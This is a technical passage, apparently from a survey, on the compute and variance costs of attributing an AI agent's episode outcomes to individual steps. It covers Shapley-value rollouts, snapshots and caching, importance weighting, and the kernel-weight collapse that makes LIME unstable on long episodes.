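If a coalition removes only step 40, its first 39 steps are identical to the recorded ones. The user can skip them by starting from a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the environment and the agent's context. If the removed step is equally likely to be any of the T steps, this saves (T − 1)/2 steps on average, or about half the episode. It saves only a third of the tokens read, because the remaining calls come later and have longer contexts.

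Most coalitions in a Shapley estimate remove many steps, so the first removal usually comes early. If a coalition removes m of the T steps at random, the average number of unchanged steps before the first removal is (T − m)/(m + 1). For 50 removals out of 100, that is about one step. Averaged over the coalitions in a permutation walk, it is about 3 steps out of 100, or 5.5 out of 1,000, so starting from a snapshot of the recorded episode skips very few steps.

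Permutation sampling allows another kind of reuse. Successive coalitions in a walk differ only at one step, i, so their rollouts follow the same rules until then. The second coalition's rollout can branch from the first's just before step i and still be a valid random draw. This again saves about half the steps, but it requires snapshots throughout every rollout and makes the errors in successive coalition values correlated. KernelSHAP can't reuse rollouts this way because it draws its coalitions independently.

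For software tasks, frequent snapshots are now practical. Liu and colleagues' SPROUT, which retries failed attempts from intermediate points, saves the disk and the agent's context after every turn, storing only what has changed. It can also branch from earlier branches, as the permutation scheme would require. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores running processes as well as files, taking about 11 milliseconds for a snapshot and about 2 for a restoration. Restoring a state by copying the files and re-executing the earlier actions instead took 14.2 seconds. About half of that was re-execution, which takes longer for states later in the episode.

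A prompt cache can be reused only up to the first changed token. The model has to reprocess everything after that, including the actions that were kept, because the text before them is different. Caches also expire. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the TraceLab data that 96% of a call's input was cached when the previous call was less than a minute earlier, and 17% when it was more than an hour earlier. An explanation of last week's failure would therefore start with an almost empty cache.

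Running many rollouts at once can also cause cache misses. Huang and Liu simulated agent sessions on a server with enough memory for about 18 average contexts. They raised the arrival rate to 2.5 times normal for five minutes and compared each run with an identical run without the burst. In 9 of 12 pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded. About 90% of its input missed the cache, and its throughput was still less than half of normal an hour later. In an earlier set of ten runs with a cap on active sessions, the same bursts never had a lasting effect. Someone who explains an episode on their own server would need a similar cap on simultaneous rollouts.

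### What does a faithful rollout require?

Every rollout has to start from the right state, and one rollout must not affect the next. This is easier when only files need to be restored. SPROUT can ignore the computer's memory because it forbids background processes, so everything that lasts beyond a turn is on disk. For agents that use a browser, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes snapshots that also include browser memory, but cautions that its checks cannot prove that two states are equivalent when external services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to the affected state of remote services, even those that offer no way to save it.

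Recorded tool results can reliably replace a live environment only while the agent makes the same calls as before. A redrawn step may search for a different file, and the recording will have no result for that search. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore calls for an explicit rule for unmatched calls and for resetting any simulated state between attempts.

Chawla and Koul's *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for testing changes to an agent's code, replays some calls from the record and runs others live. It stops with an error if the agent makes a replayed call more or fewer times than it did originally. This suits software tests but would interrupt many of the rollouts needed for a Shapley estimate, so those rollouts mostly need working or simulated tools. Sessions with a human user also need a simulated user, because a real one won't answer the agent's new questions across a thousand rollouts.

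Actions with outside effects need a safe substitute. If an agent issued a refund at step 30, about half the coalitions keep that step, and each of their rollouts would issue the refund again. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, describes a replay mode that used stored model responses but left the tools live. In one test, the replay tried to open a connection to a real host. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a sandbox, and Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools.

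Hosted models are also harder to replay because they can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah reports how often a replayed call reproduces the recorded action rather than assuming it does. In Shah's tests, a single-stream local model with a fixed seed did replay exactly. Enforcing determinism on a larger server is possible, but *AgentReplay* (2026) notes that it restricts which computing routines the server can use and how it can divide the work.

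Exact repetition matters less for coalition values than for debugging. Kept actions need no model call, and redrawn actions are supposed to be random, so a little extra randomness does no harm if the original run had it too. A change in the model is worse because it alters the probabilities that v(S) measures. Another paper on the same recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), warns that re-running a prompt on a hosted model a month later is a new experiment. If half the coalitions run before an update and half after it, the Shapley estimates will mix the effects of steps with the effect of the update.

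### Explaining each decision separately

None of this is necessary if the user only wants to know why the agent chose each action. The players are then the d features of one observation, so a 60-step episode takes 60 times as many coalition values as one decision. With 10 features, exact Shapley values require 1,024 coalition values per decision, or 61,440 for the episode. No coalition combines features from different steps, so the explanations cannot show that two steps together caused a failure.

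One coalition value may still take a lot of computation, because it is an average over matching states. According to Beechey and Şimşek, the computation needed for an exact explanation is on the order of 2ᵈ times the number of states. It grows with the horizon only if longer episodes reach more states.

Total compute grows linearly with T only if late decisions take no more compute than early ones. A language-model agent's context grows at each step, so reading it from scratch for every coalition would again make the total grow with T². If the features are all in the latest observation, at the end of the prompt, caching the unchanged history can remove most of that growth. Explaining how each decision's features affect the final outcome takes a number of steps proportional to T² over the whole episode, because every coalition has to run from that decision to the end, which is about T/2 steps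 on average even with snapshots.

### Multiplying by the number of coalitions

When an explanation assigns credit to whole steps, the number of coalitions to evaluate grows roughly linearly with the episode length T, provided the outcome is bounded and the user fixes the absolute error. The total compute therefore grows roughly as T times the compute for one coalition, ignoring logarithmic factors.

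| Evaluation | One coalition | Whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Masked replay, recurrent network | T | T² |
| Masked replay, full attention | T to T² | T² to T³ |
| Rollout, in agent steps | T | T² |
| Rollout, in tokens read as the context grows | T² | T³ |

Explaining an episode of T steps by rollouts therefore takes about T² agent steps, times a constant that depends on the accuracy. Some of Musco and Witter's tests use ten coalitions per step. At that budget, a 100-step episode takes 1,000 coalitions and 100,000 agent steps, while a 1,000-step episode takes 10,000 coalitions and 10 million agent steps. If each step adds 500 tokens and makes one model call, the total number of tokens read rises from 2.5 billion to 2.5 trillion. Caching lowers the price in both cases, but the price still grows about 860-fold for an episode ten times as long. Compacting the context regularly would bring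 the growth in tokens back towards T².

Waiting time can grow more slowly than total compute because different coalitions can run in parallel. The steps within a rollout have to run in order, so with enough machines the time is proportional to T. The whole explanation takes at least as long as one rollout, and Liu and colleagues note that one attempt at a long software task can take hours.

A model call in TraceLab cost about $0.11 on average at the providers' list prices. If the policy has to act at half the steps, the 1,000 coalitions for a 100-step episode would cost about $5,500 with one rollout each. For 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives about $550,000, even if the price per call didn't rise as the context grew.

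## Why does random error dominate at long horizons?

The $5,500 for explaining a 100-step episode covers only one rollout of each coalition. A single rollout either succeeds or fails, so it gives a very rough estimate of the probability of success. Averaging out this randomness can take far more rollouts than averaging over the orders in which steps join the coalition.

### Two sources of variance

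To estimate the marginal contribution of step i, permutation sampling takes the average outcome of K rollouts with the step kept, and subtracts the average outcome of K rollouts without it. Let s² be the outcome noise, the variance of the outcome between rollouts of the same coalition. Each average then has variance s²/K, and the difference between two independent averages has variance 2s²/K. The true contribution also depends on which steps joined earlier. If V is its variance over random orders, the variance of one sampled contribution is

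$$V + \frac{2s^2}{K}$$

(If the noise differs between coalitions, 2s² stands for the average sum of the two variances.)

In the earlier two-step example, step 1 contributes 0.2 or 0.7 depending on the order, so V is 0.0625. With one rollout per coalition, the noise term is 0.275, more than four times V.

### Why one rollout per coalition is best

Suppose the user can afford R rollouts. A walk through one order visits T + 1 coalitions, so R rollouts pay for m = R/[K(T + 1)] walks. The variance of a step's estimated Shapley value is then

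$$\frac{1}{m}\left(V + \frac{2s^2}{K}\right) = \frac{(T+1)\,(KV + 2s^2)}{R}$$

Raising K increases the first term in the brackets and leaves the second unchanged, so K = 1 gives the smallest variance. Using the same number of rollouts for new walks averages out the noise just as well as repeating a coalition does, and it also covers more orders. The table shows this for step 1 of the example, with 600 rollouts in every row.

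| Rollouts per coalition, K | Walks, m | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.25 |

Covert and Lee apply the same idea to KernelSHAP. They show that computing the Shapley values for each fixed draw of the randomness and then averaging them gives the same answer as averaging the outcomes first. A regression on one random result per coalition therefore converges to the right values. They tested this on two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, where the random draw is the choice of data point. Averaging over the data for each coalition first was so slow that they could not run it to convergence.

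Their method needs good estimates for the empty and full coalitions, because these determine the total effect D, but getting them takes relatively few rollouts. With 100 rollouts of each coalition, the standard deviation of the estimate of D is at most about 0.07 for a pass/fail outcome, and the unbiased version of KernelSHAP divides that error equally among the T steps.

The argument for K = 1 assumes that a second rollout of a coalition takes as much compute as the first. If setting up each new coalition takes c₀ and each rollout takes c₁, the best K is about √(2s²c₀ / Vc₁). In the example, this gives K = 2 if setting up a coalition takes as much compute as one rollout.

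### What one rollout makes harder to check

With K = 1, the user can still calculate a standard error from the spread between walks, but cannot tell how much of the spread comes from V and how much from noise. A large V would mean that the step's effect depends on other steps, which is useful to know when fixing the agent. Jia and Pei (2026) face a similar problem in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, which values datasets when each contributor supplies a random sample. They want to know how much a contributor's Shapley value varies from one draw of the data to the next, but if they sample only a few orders per draw, their estimate of this variance also includes the error from sampling orders. In their worked example, with two draws and two orders each, the first contributor's estimated variance is 0.125. We would expect the spread between orders alone to add about 0.6, so we can learn almost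 nothing about the data from the 0.125.

A user can separate the two parts for the episode as a whole by repeating a few rollouts. Half the squared difference between two rollouts of the same coalition is an unbiased estimate of s², so a user could run every tenth coalition twice, which adds only 10% more rollouts.

Reusing saved coalition values can also make the standard error too small, so Shah runs new rollouts whenever a coalition comes up again. If a user runs each of the four coalitions in the example once and reuses the results for thousands of walks, the calculated standard error for step 1 approaches zero, but the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.37 from the noise in those four rollouts.

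The individual credits can be wrong even when their total is correct. If the outcomes along a walk are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the four steps receive credits of 1, −1, 0 and 1. The second outcome, a random 1, raises the first step's credit and lowers the second step's by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. The total of all T credits is therefore no noisier than a difference between two rollouts, even if every individual credit is mostly noise.

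### How the noise grows with the horizon

The variance of a return is the sum of the variances of the T rewards plus the covariances between them. If each reward has variance σ², the return has variance Tσ² when the rewards are independent and T²σ² when they are perfectly correlated. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) describes an environment where the second case can arise. The first action sends the agent down one of two paths, and every step then earns 1 point on the first path and nothing on the second. An agent that chooses at random gets a return of about T or 0, so the variance is about T²/4.

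Most tasks lie between these extremes. If the correlation between two rewards is 0.9 for adjacent steps, 0.81 for steps two apart and so on, the variance of a long episode's return is about 19Tσ². The variance again grows in proportion to T, but with a much larger constant.

Discounting puts a cap on the variance. The table takes σ² = 1 and a discount of 1% per step.

| Outcome | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
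|---|---|---|---|
| Return, independent rewards | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Return, perfectly correlated rewards | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Discounted return, independent rewards | 9 | 44 | 50 |
| Discounted return, perfectly correlated rewards | 91 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Success or failure | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 |

Suppose an action changes the return by 1 point, and the user wants a standard error of 0.5 points. If rewards are independent, the noise alone requires 800 walks at T = 100 and 8,000 at T = 1,000. Each walk also has ten times as many rollouts at T = 1,000, so the total rises from about 80,000 rollouts to 8 million. If rewards are perfectly correlated, the total rises from 8 million to 8 billion.

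A step can't affect rewards that came before it, so the user can remove part of this noise by leaving those rewards out when comparing the two coalitions. If rewards are independent, this halves the noise on average, but the credits no longer add up exactly to the measured total effect.

### Success or failure

A pass/fail outcome with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which never exceeds ¼. A sampled contribution is the difference between two such outcomes, so if the two runs are independent, the variance of this noise is at most ½ for an episode of any length. But each step's effect may shrink as episodes get longer, while the noise stays the same. If 100 steps share a total effect of 0.8 equally, each has a Shapley value of 0.008, while a single sampled contribution can have a standard deviation of about 0.7.

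V often shrinks as well. If keeping one more recorded step never makes failure less likely, V averages at most 1/T over the T steps. At T = 1,000, that average is at most 0.001, and the noise can be 500 times as large.

Under the same condition, 400 walks were enough for a typical whole-vector error of 0.05 when the coalition values were exact. Using one rollout per coalition raises the upper limit on the mean squared error from 1/m to (1 + T/2)/m. At T = 1,000, guaranteeing the same typical error takes about 200,000 walks, or 200 million rollouts.

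KernelSHAP does better because it uses every rollout to estimate the values for all the steps. Li, Yu and Low's formula for the mean squared error of unbiased KernelSHAP depends only on the largest size a value can have, so it also holds when the values are single results of 0 or 1. If we subtract ½ from each result and use their compromise distribution of coalition sizes, about 930,000 rollouts are enough for a whole-vector error of 0.05 at T = 1,000.

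Outcome noise removes much of the benefit of other improvements. The original KernelSHAP outperforms the unbiased version because it fits a linear model, but no model of v can predict the random part of a single rollout. After the user subtracts ½ from each result, every value is ½ or −½, so the mean square is ¼. If the failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, even a perfect model of v reduces this mean square only to about 0.2.

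Reversed pairs have the same limitation. Mitchell and colleagues explain that pairing lowers the variance to the extent that the two results are negatively correlated, and independent noise weakens that correlation. In the two-step example, pairing removes all the error if the coalition values are exact, but reduces the variance by only 19% with one rollout per coalition.

### Common random numbers

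The noise term 2s² assumes that the two rollouts are independent, but the user can often make them share their luck. This technique, *common random numbers*, gives both rollouts the same random draws, so that an unusually easy or difficult run affects both outcomes. If the outcomes then have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

$$2s^2(1-\rho)$$

A correlation of 0.8 cuts the noise to a fifth, while a correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 10%. The estimate remains unbiased because each rollout on its own is still an ordinary random run.

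*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, traces the technique back to 1953. The technique can also be applied to the model's own choices. A language model picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so two models with similar probabilities will often pick the same token if they use the same random number. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that sharing random numbers in this way can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmark datasets.

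Long episodes make it harder to keep ρ high. *DC-Ada* (2026), a paper on teams of robots, describes the favourable case as a small change that leaves the two trajectories similar. But a small change can also lead to a different action, then a different observation, and then further differences. Suppose two runs that are still identical have a 5% chance of separating at each step, and their outcomes are independent once they do. Then ρ is the probability that they never separate, which is 0.6 over 10 steps, 0.08 over 50 and 0.006 over 100.

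Two runs of a language-model agent may diverge immediately, because a redrawn message usually differs in wording from the recorded one even if both request the same action. Shah therefore describes common random numbers as difficult to use for such agents and leaves them for future work. Users of a hosted model may also be unable to control the random draws.

Some evidence suggests that similar runs end in similar ways. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured how far an agent's attempts at the same task drifted apart in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Across 100 groups of attempts, the average difference between action sequences after 15 steps had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the variance of the final reward. This correlation is only moderate, so runs that have drifted apart may still share much of the randomness in their outcomes, for instance if both depend on whether the same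 website is down.

The two runs share that kind of luck only if they use each random draw for the same event. If they take draws in order from a list and one run makes an extra tool call, the draws will be mismatched for the rest of the episode. *Luck Is Not Skill* describes a remedy that assigns each draw by a label for the event, such as "the second request to this website", instead of by position in the list.

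Common random numbers can even increase the variance of the difference between two rollouts. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors is locked, and the kept action leads to one door and the redrawn action to the other. If both rollouts share the toss, exactly one succeeds. Their outcomes have a correlation of −1, so the variance of the difference is twice what it would be with separate tosses.

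### Reusing old episodes

A user with thousands of recorded episodes might try to avoid new rollouts through *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one policy would perform from episodes produced by another. The standard method is *importance weighting*. It divides the probability of each action under the policy of interest by its probability under the policy that produced the data, then multiplies these ratios over an episode to get the episode's weight. Episodes that the policy of interest would produce more often than the other policy would get larger weights, and the weighted average outcome is unbiased.

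The average weight is 1, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. If the squared ratio at each step averages 1.1 regardless of the earlier steps, the squared weight averages 1.1ᵀ, which is about 2.6 at T = 10 and 13,800 at T = 100.

To estimate a coalition value v(S) from the agent's ordinary runs, the user needs runs that took the recorded action at every step in S, the kept steps. Any other run gets a weight of zero. If the agent takes each recorded action with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, the squared importance ratio at a kept step averages 1.1, and only about one run in 13,800 takes all the recorded actions over 100 kept steps. With 50 kept steps, the figure is about one run in 117, or one in 10¹⁵ if the agent takes each recorded action only half the time.

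Liu, Tang and colleagues named this problem the *curse of horizon* in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). Liu, Bacon and Brunskill later proved that, under fairly general conditions, the variance grows at least exponentially with T. They also showed that the weight of an episode almost surely tends to zero as T grows, even though its expected value is 1. A moderate sample will therefore usually contain only tiny weights, so the estimate will be far too low, and its calculated standard error may be misleadingly small.

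Training a language model on text from an earlier version of itself creates the same problem, with tokens in place of steps. *VESPO* (2026) describes full-sequence weights as impractical because their variance grows exponentially with length, and notes that the common remedy of normalising by length introduces bias. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that token, which has lower variance than the full product, though the variance still accumulates. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), dropping the weights removes the variance that large weights cause, but the resulting bias grows as the two policies move apart. One message from an agent can contain hundreds of tokens, so the problem can arise within a single step.

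### Can a better estimator avoid the curse?

*Per-decision* weighting multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions can't have affected it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the episode. If the only reward is for success or failure at the end, the weight is still the full product, so the method doesn't help.

Liu, Tang and colleagues instead weight each state by how often the two policies visit it. In their example, states lie on a circle, and one policy moves mostly clockwise while the other moves mostly anticlockwise. The product of ratios has exponentially large variance, yet both policies visit every state equally often, so the user needs only the ratio for the current action, however long the episode is.

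Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show that the variance of the estimated return grows no faster than T² if these ratios are bounded and the user knows them exactly. This greatly reduces the variance for long episodes but may not reduce it for short ones. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with the full product, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state weights.

Weighting by state requires different episodes to reach the same states, which a language-model agent's episodes hardly ever do. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, show that if the state is the history, the state ratio becomes the product of all the earlier action ratios again. For environments with a smaller hidden state, they study a method that uses later observations as evidence about that state. The method can avoid exponential growth, but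 only if the recorded episodes cover the hidden states well and their later events reveal enough about those states.

Those conditions may not be enough for policies that depend on the history, such as a language-model agent's. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) constructs two policies that differ only after one sequence of actions. One always earns a return of 1 and the other always earns 0, but a method that learns only from how the policies act on the recorded histories needs on the order of 2ᵀ episodes to tell them apart.

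In *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, Jajoo (2026) proves that a similar limit can apply even to the best possible estimator. An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical, and the unknown is which lane it enters if it continues at the first step. The policy being evaluated always continues, but the policy that produced the data often passes through gates that reset the lane, and each reset erases the evidence. Identifying the correct lane 90% of the time takes 43 recorded episodes of 4 steps, but 143,982 episodes of 24 steps. Seven fresh runs of the policy being evaluated are enough at any length. Jajoo designed this example as a worst case, but coalitions can resemble it because they force sequences of actions that ordinary runs rarely contain.

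Importance weighting is more promising for small changes. If a coalition forces only one or two actions that the agent often takes anyway, many old episodes will have useful weights. A Shapley estimate also requires coalitions that keep dozens of steps, and new rollouts are usually better for those.

### When bias matters more

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. An unbiased estimator's mean squared error is therefore just its variance (*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, 2023). Permutation sampling with faithful rollouts is unbiased, so all its error is random. Nearly all of the original KernelSHAP's error was also random in Covert and Lee's experiments.

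Those experiments compared the estimates with the true Shapley values for the chosen v. They did not test whether v accurately describes the effect of removing a feature. If it does not, taking more samples brings the estimate closer to an incorrect value.

Masked replay can be biased because the model may respond to the blanks themselves. Suppose each blanked step raises the predicted probability of failure by 0.002 only because the model has rarely seen blanks. Every step's credit is then 0.002 too low, and the total over 100 steps is 0.2 too low. If the model is deterministic, s² is zero and the only random error comes from the choice of coalitions. Sampling more coalitions reduces that error but not the bias, so the confidence intervals shrink around the wrong values.

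An unreliable judge can also bias rollouts. If a language model decides whether each episode succeeded and mislabels a random 10% of successes and 10% of failures, every credit shrinks to 80% of its true size. Mistakes that depend on what the agent did can also change the ranking of steps, for example if the judge favours runs that end with a confident message. Shah prefers outcomes that a fixed rule can check.

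A learned *critic*, a model that predicts the outcome without a rollout, replaces random error with bias. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) gives a worst-case bound on how much errors in coalition values can distort the Shapley values, and notes that most patterns of error have a much smaller effect. Unrelated errors tend to cancel when the formula averages over coalitions, but systematic errors don't. For example, if a critic overestimates every coalition with step i by 0.01 and underestimates every coalition without it by 0.01, the step's credit is 0.02 too high.

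Whether the critic is more accurate than rollouts depends on the budget. With pass/fail noise at its maximum, the random error of permutation sampling falls to 0.02 after about 1,250 walks, or 125,000 rollouts for a 100-step episode. Beyond that, the critic's bias is the larger error. If the true credits are around 0.008, however, neither method can show which steps mattered with an error of 0.02.

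Comparing the critic with a few hundred fresh rollouts would reveal a large overall bias, but a small error in one step's credit is much harder to find. Measuring it to a standard error of 0.01 can take 5,000 sampled contributions, or 10,000 rollouts, as many as it would take to estimate that credit without the critic.

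## Why does LIME become unstable when there are many steps?

LIME starts from coalition values, as SHAP does, so long rollouts and outcome noise increase the computation it needs in the same way. LIME also has its own problem with how it weights samples. On a long episode, one common weighting gives almost no weight to nearly every sample, and another gives distant samples almost the same weight as close ones.

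### The procedure

With steps as the units, LIME works like this:

1. Draw n random masks, each of which keeps or removes every step with probability ½.
2. Evaluate the coalition value v for each mask, by masked replay or by a rollout.
3. Give each mask a weight π, which is larger for masks closer to the original episode.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted values by *ridge regression*, which penalizes large coefficients.
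5. Report the coefficients, or only the largest few.

The fourth step is the weighted fit described earlier, with the penalty λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_T²), where w_j is the coefficient of step j of the sequence and λ is 1 by default.

The linear model has T + 1 unknowns, one for each step and one for the intercept w₀. Determining them therefore requires at least T + 1 distinct masks, even if every coalition value is exact. With fewer masks, many different sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the penalty selects the smallest ones. LIME's usual 1,000 masks for an image would be too few for an episode of 1,000 steps.

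### How the weights collapse

One common kernel gives a mask that removes r steps the weight

$$\pi = e^{-r/\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the *kernel width*. At the default width for images, 0.25, each additional removal divides the weight by e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) works out the consequences for an input with 20 units. A mask that removes half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only masks that keep at least 19 units have much influence, and these make up about 2 in every 100,000 masks. A sample of 1,000 masks has a 2% chance of containing any of them.

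With 100 steps, the share of masks that keep at least 99 of them falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. An episode with half its steps masked has a weight of about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

The ridge penalty then dominates the fit. If none of 1,000 masks keeps 19 or more of 20 units, their weights add up to at most 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹. For outcomes between 0 and 1, even a perfect fit could reduce the weighted error by no more than that. A single coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.01 to the penalty, so the best solution keeps every coefficient within about 4 millionths of zero. Adding the original episode to the sample doesn't help, because the intercept can match it without using any steps.

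LIME can still rank these tiny coefficients, but the ranking depends almost entirely on the few masks that removed the fewest units (typically three or four out of 20). Changing the random seed changes the masks and can change the ranking.

Turning off the penalty lets the coefficients grow, but the fit still depends on very few masks. A standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*, (Σπ)²/Σπ², the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For a large sample, the effective share is

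$$\left[\frac{(1+q)^2}{2\,(1+q^2)}\right]^{T}, \qquad q = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$$

| Kernel width | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in a million | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 1 | 2% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| 5 | 99% | 96% | 67% |

The share shrinks exponentially with T at any fixed width, though very slowly at width 5. Even fairly equal weights can also be too small. At width 5 and T = 1,000, the average weight is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so a penalty of 1 would push the coefficients towards zero unless the user rescaled the weights.

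Experiments by Tan and colleagues fit this account. At small widths, removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable, but removing the penalty made it only slightly more stable. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

The kernel width σ can also grow with the number of units, as it does in LIME's default for tabular data (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). Under the kernel above, the weight of a half-masked episode stays constant only if σ grows in proportion to √T.

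### Putting the kernel into the sampling

Tan and colleagues propose a more direct remedy. Their method, GLIME-Binomial, more often draws the masks that LIME would weight heavily, instead of drawing all masks equally and giving most of them almost no weight. It keeps each unit with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and gives every mask the same weight. As the sample grows, it approaches the same answer as LIME.

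The GLIME paper's theorem for LIME guarantees a given accuracy with a sample of order d⁹ · 2⁸ᵈ · e^(8/σ²), where d is the number of units. The appendix states the theorem with a smaller bound, d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · e^(4/σ²), which is the one the proof derives. Both bounds grow exponentially with d, and even the smaller one grows more than 16-fold with each additional unit. The corresponding bound for GLIME-Binomial, d⁵ · e^(4/σ²), is polynomial in d.

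These bounds give sufficient sample sizes, so smaller samples may also work. At a width of 0.25, the factor e^(4/σ²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound for GLIME-Binomial is also far too large to use in practice. The exponential growth in LIME's bound still reflects a real problem at this width, because a uniform sample rarely contains the masks that determine the answer.

The researchers also tested both methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using ten random seeds for each. They compared the 20 highest-ranked image regions by the *Jaccard index*, the number of regions that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At width 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 regions. GLIME-Binomial gave stable lists with 200 to 400 samples.

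However, this stability may not mean much. By the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial removes each unit with a probability of about 1 in 9 million at width 0.25. For an image with 100 regions, more than 99% of runs with 400 samples would then contain only copies of the original. These runs would all produce the same explanation, but they contain no information about which region matters. The method is less stable when the kernel is wider and the masks vary. With 1,024 samples, its Jaccard index was 0.998 at width 0.25, 0.772 at 0.5, 0.725 at 1 and 0.661 at 5.

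Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random noise to the input instead of removing regions. With 1,024 samples, it scored about 0.91 at every width. Adding noise has no direct equivalent for whole steps, because a user cannot slightly remove a tool call.

### A kernel that does not collapse

The collapse depends on measuring distance by the number of units removed. Tan and colleagues chose that (Euclidean) distance explicitly. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the image version of LIME uses cosine distance by default, which depends only on the fraction of units removed, t. The weight is then

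$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a kernel width of 0.25, a half-masked input has a weight of about 0.50 whether it has 20 units or 1,000. A fully masked input still has a weight of about 0.0003. A thousand masks have a total weight of around 500, so a penalty of 1 hardly affects the coefficients.

With this kernel and no penalty, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a sample of order d⁷ · e^(4/σ²) is enough. The bound is polynomial in the number of units, but it contains the same factor of 6 × 10²⁷, and they acknowledge that it gives poor control when there are many units or the kernel is narrow.

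Cosine distance creates the opposite problem, because it barely separates near masks from distant ones when there are many steps. At T = 100, about 95% of random masks remove between 40 and 60 steps, and their weights range from 0.67 to 0.34. At T = 1,000, the weights of about 95% of masks range only from 0.55 to 0.45. Each coefficient then approximates the average outcome with the step kept minus the average outcome with it removed, with about half the other steps missing in both cases. This difference may be useful, but it is not a local explanation of the recorded episode.

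Visani, Bagli and colleagues describe a similar loss of locality for tabular data in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). With many features, all the sampled points are about equally far from the one being explained, so the kernel cannot give the nearest ones more weight. When they applied LIME to a credit-scoring model with 100 features, almost all the features appeared equally important.

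LIME for text samples differently. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, describe it as choosing k words at random and removing all their occurrences. If k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to T, on average one mask in T removes a single unit. At T = 100, that is 1% of the sample, compared with a fraction of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ under uniform sampling. Even with the narrow Euclidean kernel, about 52,000 masks would be enough on average to remove each of 100 units on its own at least once. The required sample therefore grows slightly faster than T² instead of exponentially.

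Text explanations are still unstable. Burger and colleagues compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 samples with ones based on the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two of their datasets but 71.5% on the IMDB film reviews. They found that longer documents gave less stable explanations but did not identify the source of the instability.

### What does a local explanation cost?

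A user who wants to know the effect of removing a few steps from an otherwise intact episode can draw masks that remove five steps on average, and weight them equally. Each step is then missing from only a small fraction of the sample, q = 5/T. With pass/fail outcomes of variance s², the variance of each coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{(n-T)\,q\,(1-q)}$$

The table uses the largest possible variance, s² = ¼, and a standard error of 0.05 for each step. As before, only the removed steps need policy calls.

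| Steps, T | Removed per mask | Rollouts | Policy calls | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 2,200 | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,400 | 700,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 | 5 | 21,000 | 105,000 | 21 million |

Local masks require many more rollouts, especially for long episodes, but each one calls the policy only about five times. They can therefore be cheaper when model calls are the main expense and more expensive when the environment is slow. These numbers are also far below the theoretical bounds, so LIME with a suitable sampling scheme does not need an exponentially large sample. (As before, an error of 0.05 per step is a loose standard for a 1,000-step episode.)

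### How many samples are enough?

A user can increase the sample until the explanation stops changing. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) automates this for a version of LIME that selects a few units one at a time, each time picking the unit most correlated with the part of the output that the units already selected don't explain. S-LIME tests whether that unit's lead over the runner-up would probably hold in a new sample, and enlarges the sample if the result is uncertain.

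S-LIME also uses the test to estimate how much larger the sample should be. If 1,000 masks give a p-value of 0.2 and the user requires 0.05, S-LIME next tries about 3,800 masks. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two units, so halving the gap requires four times as many masks. Because two equally important units have no gap, S-LIME sets an upper limit on the sample size.

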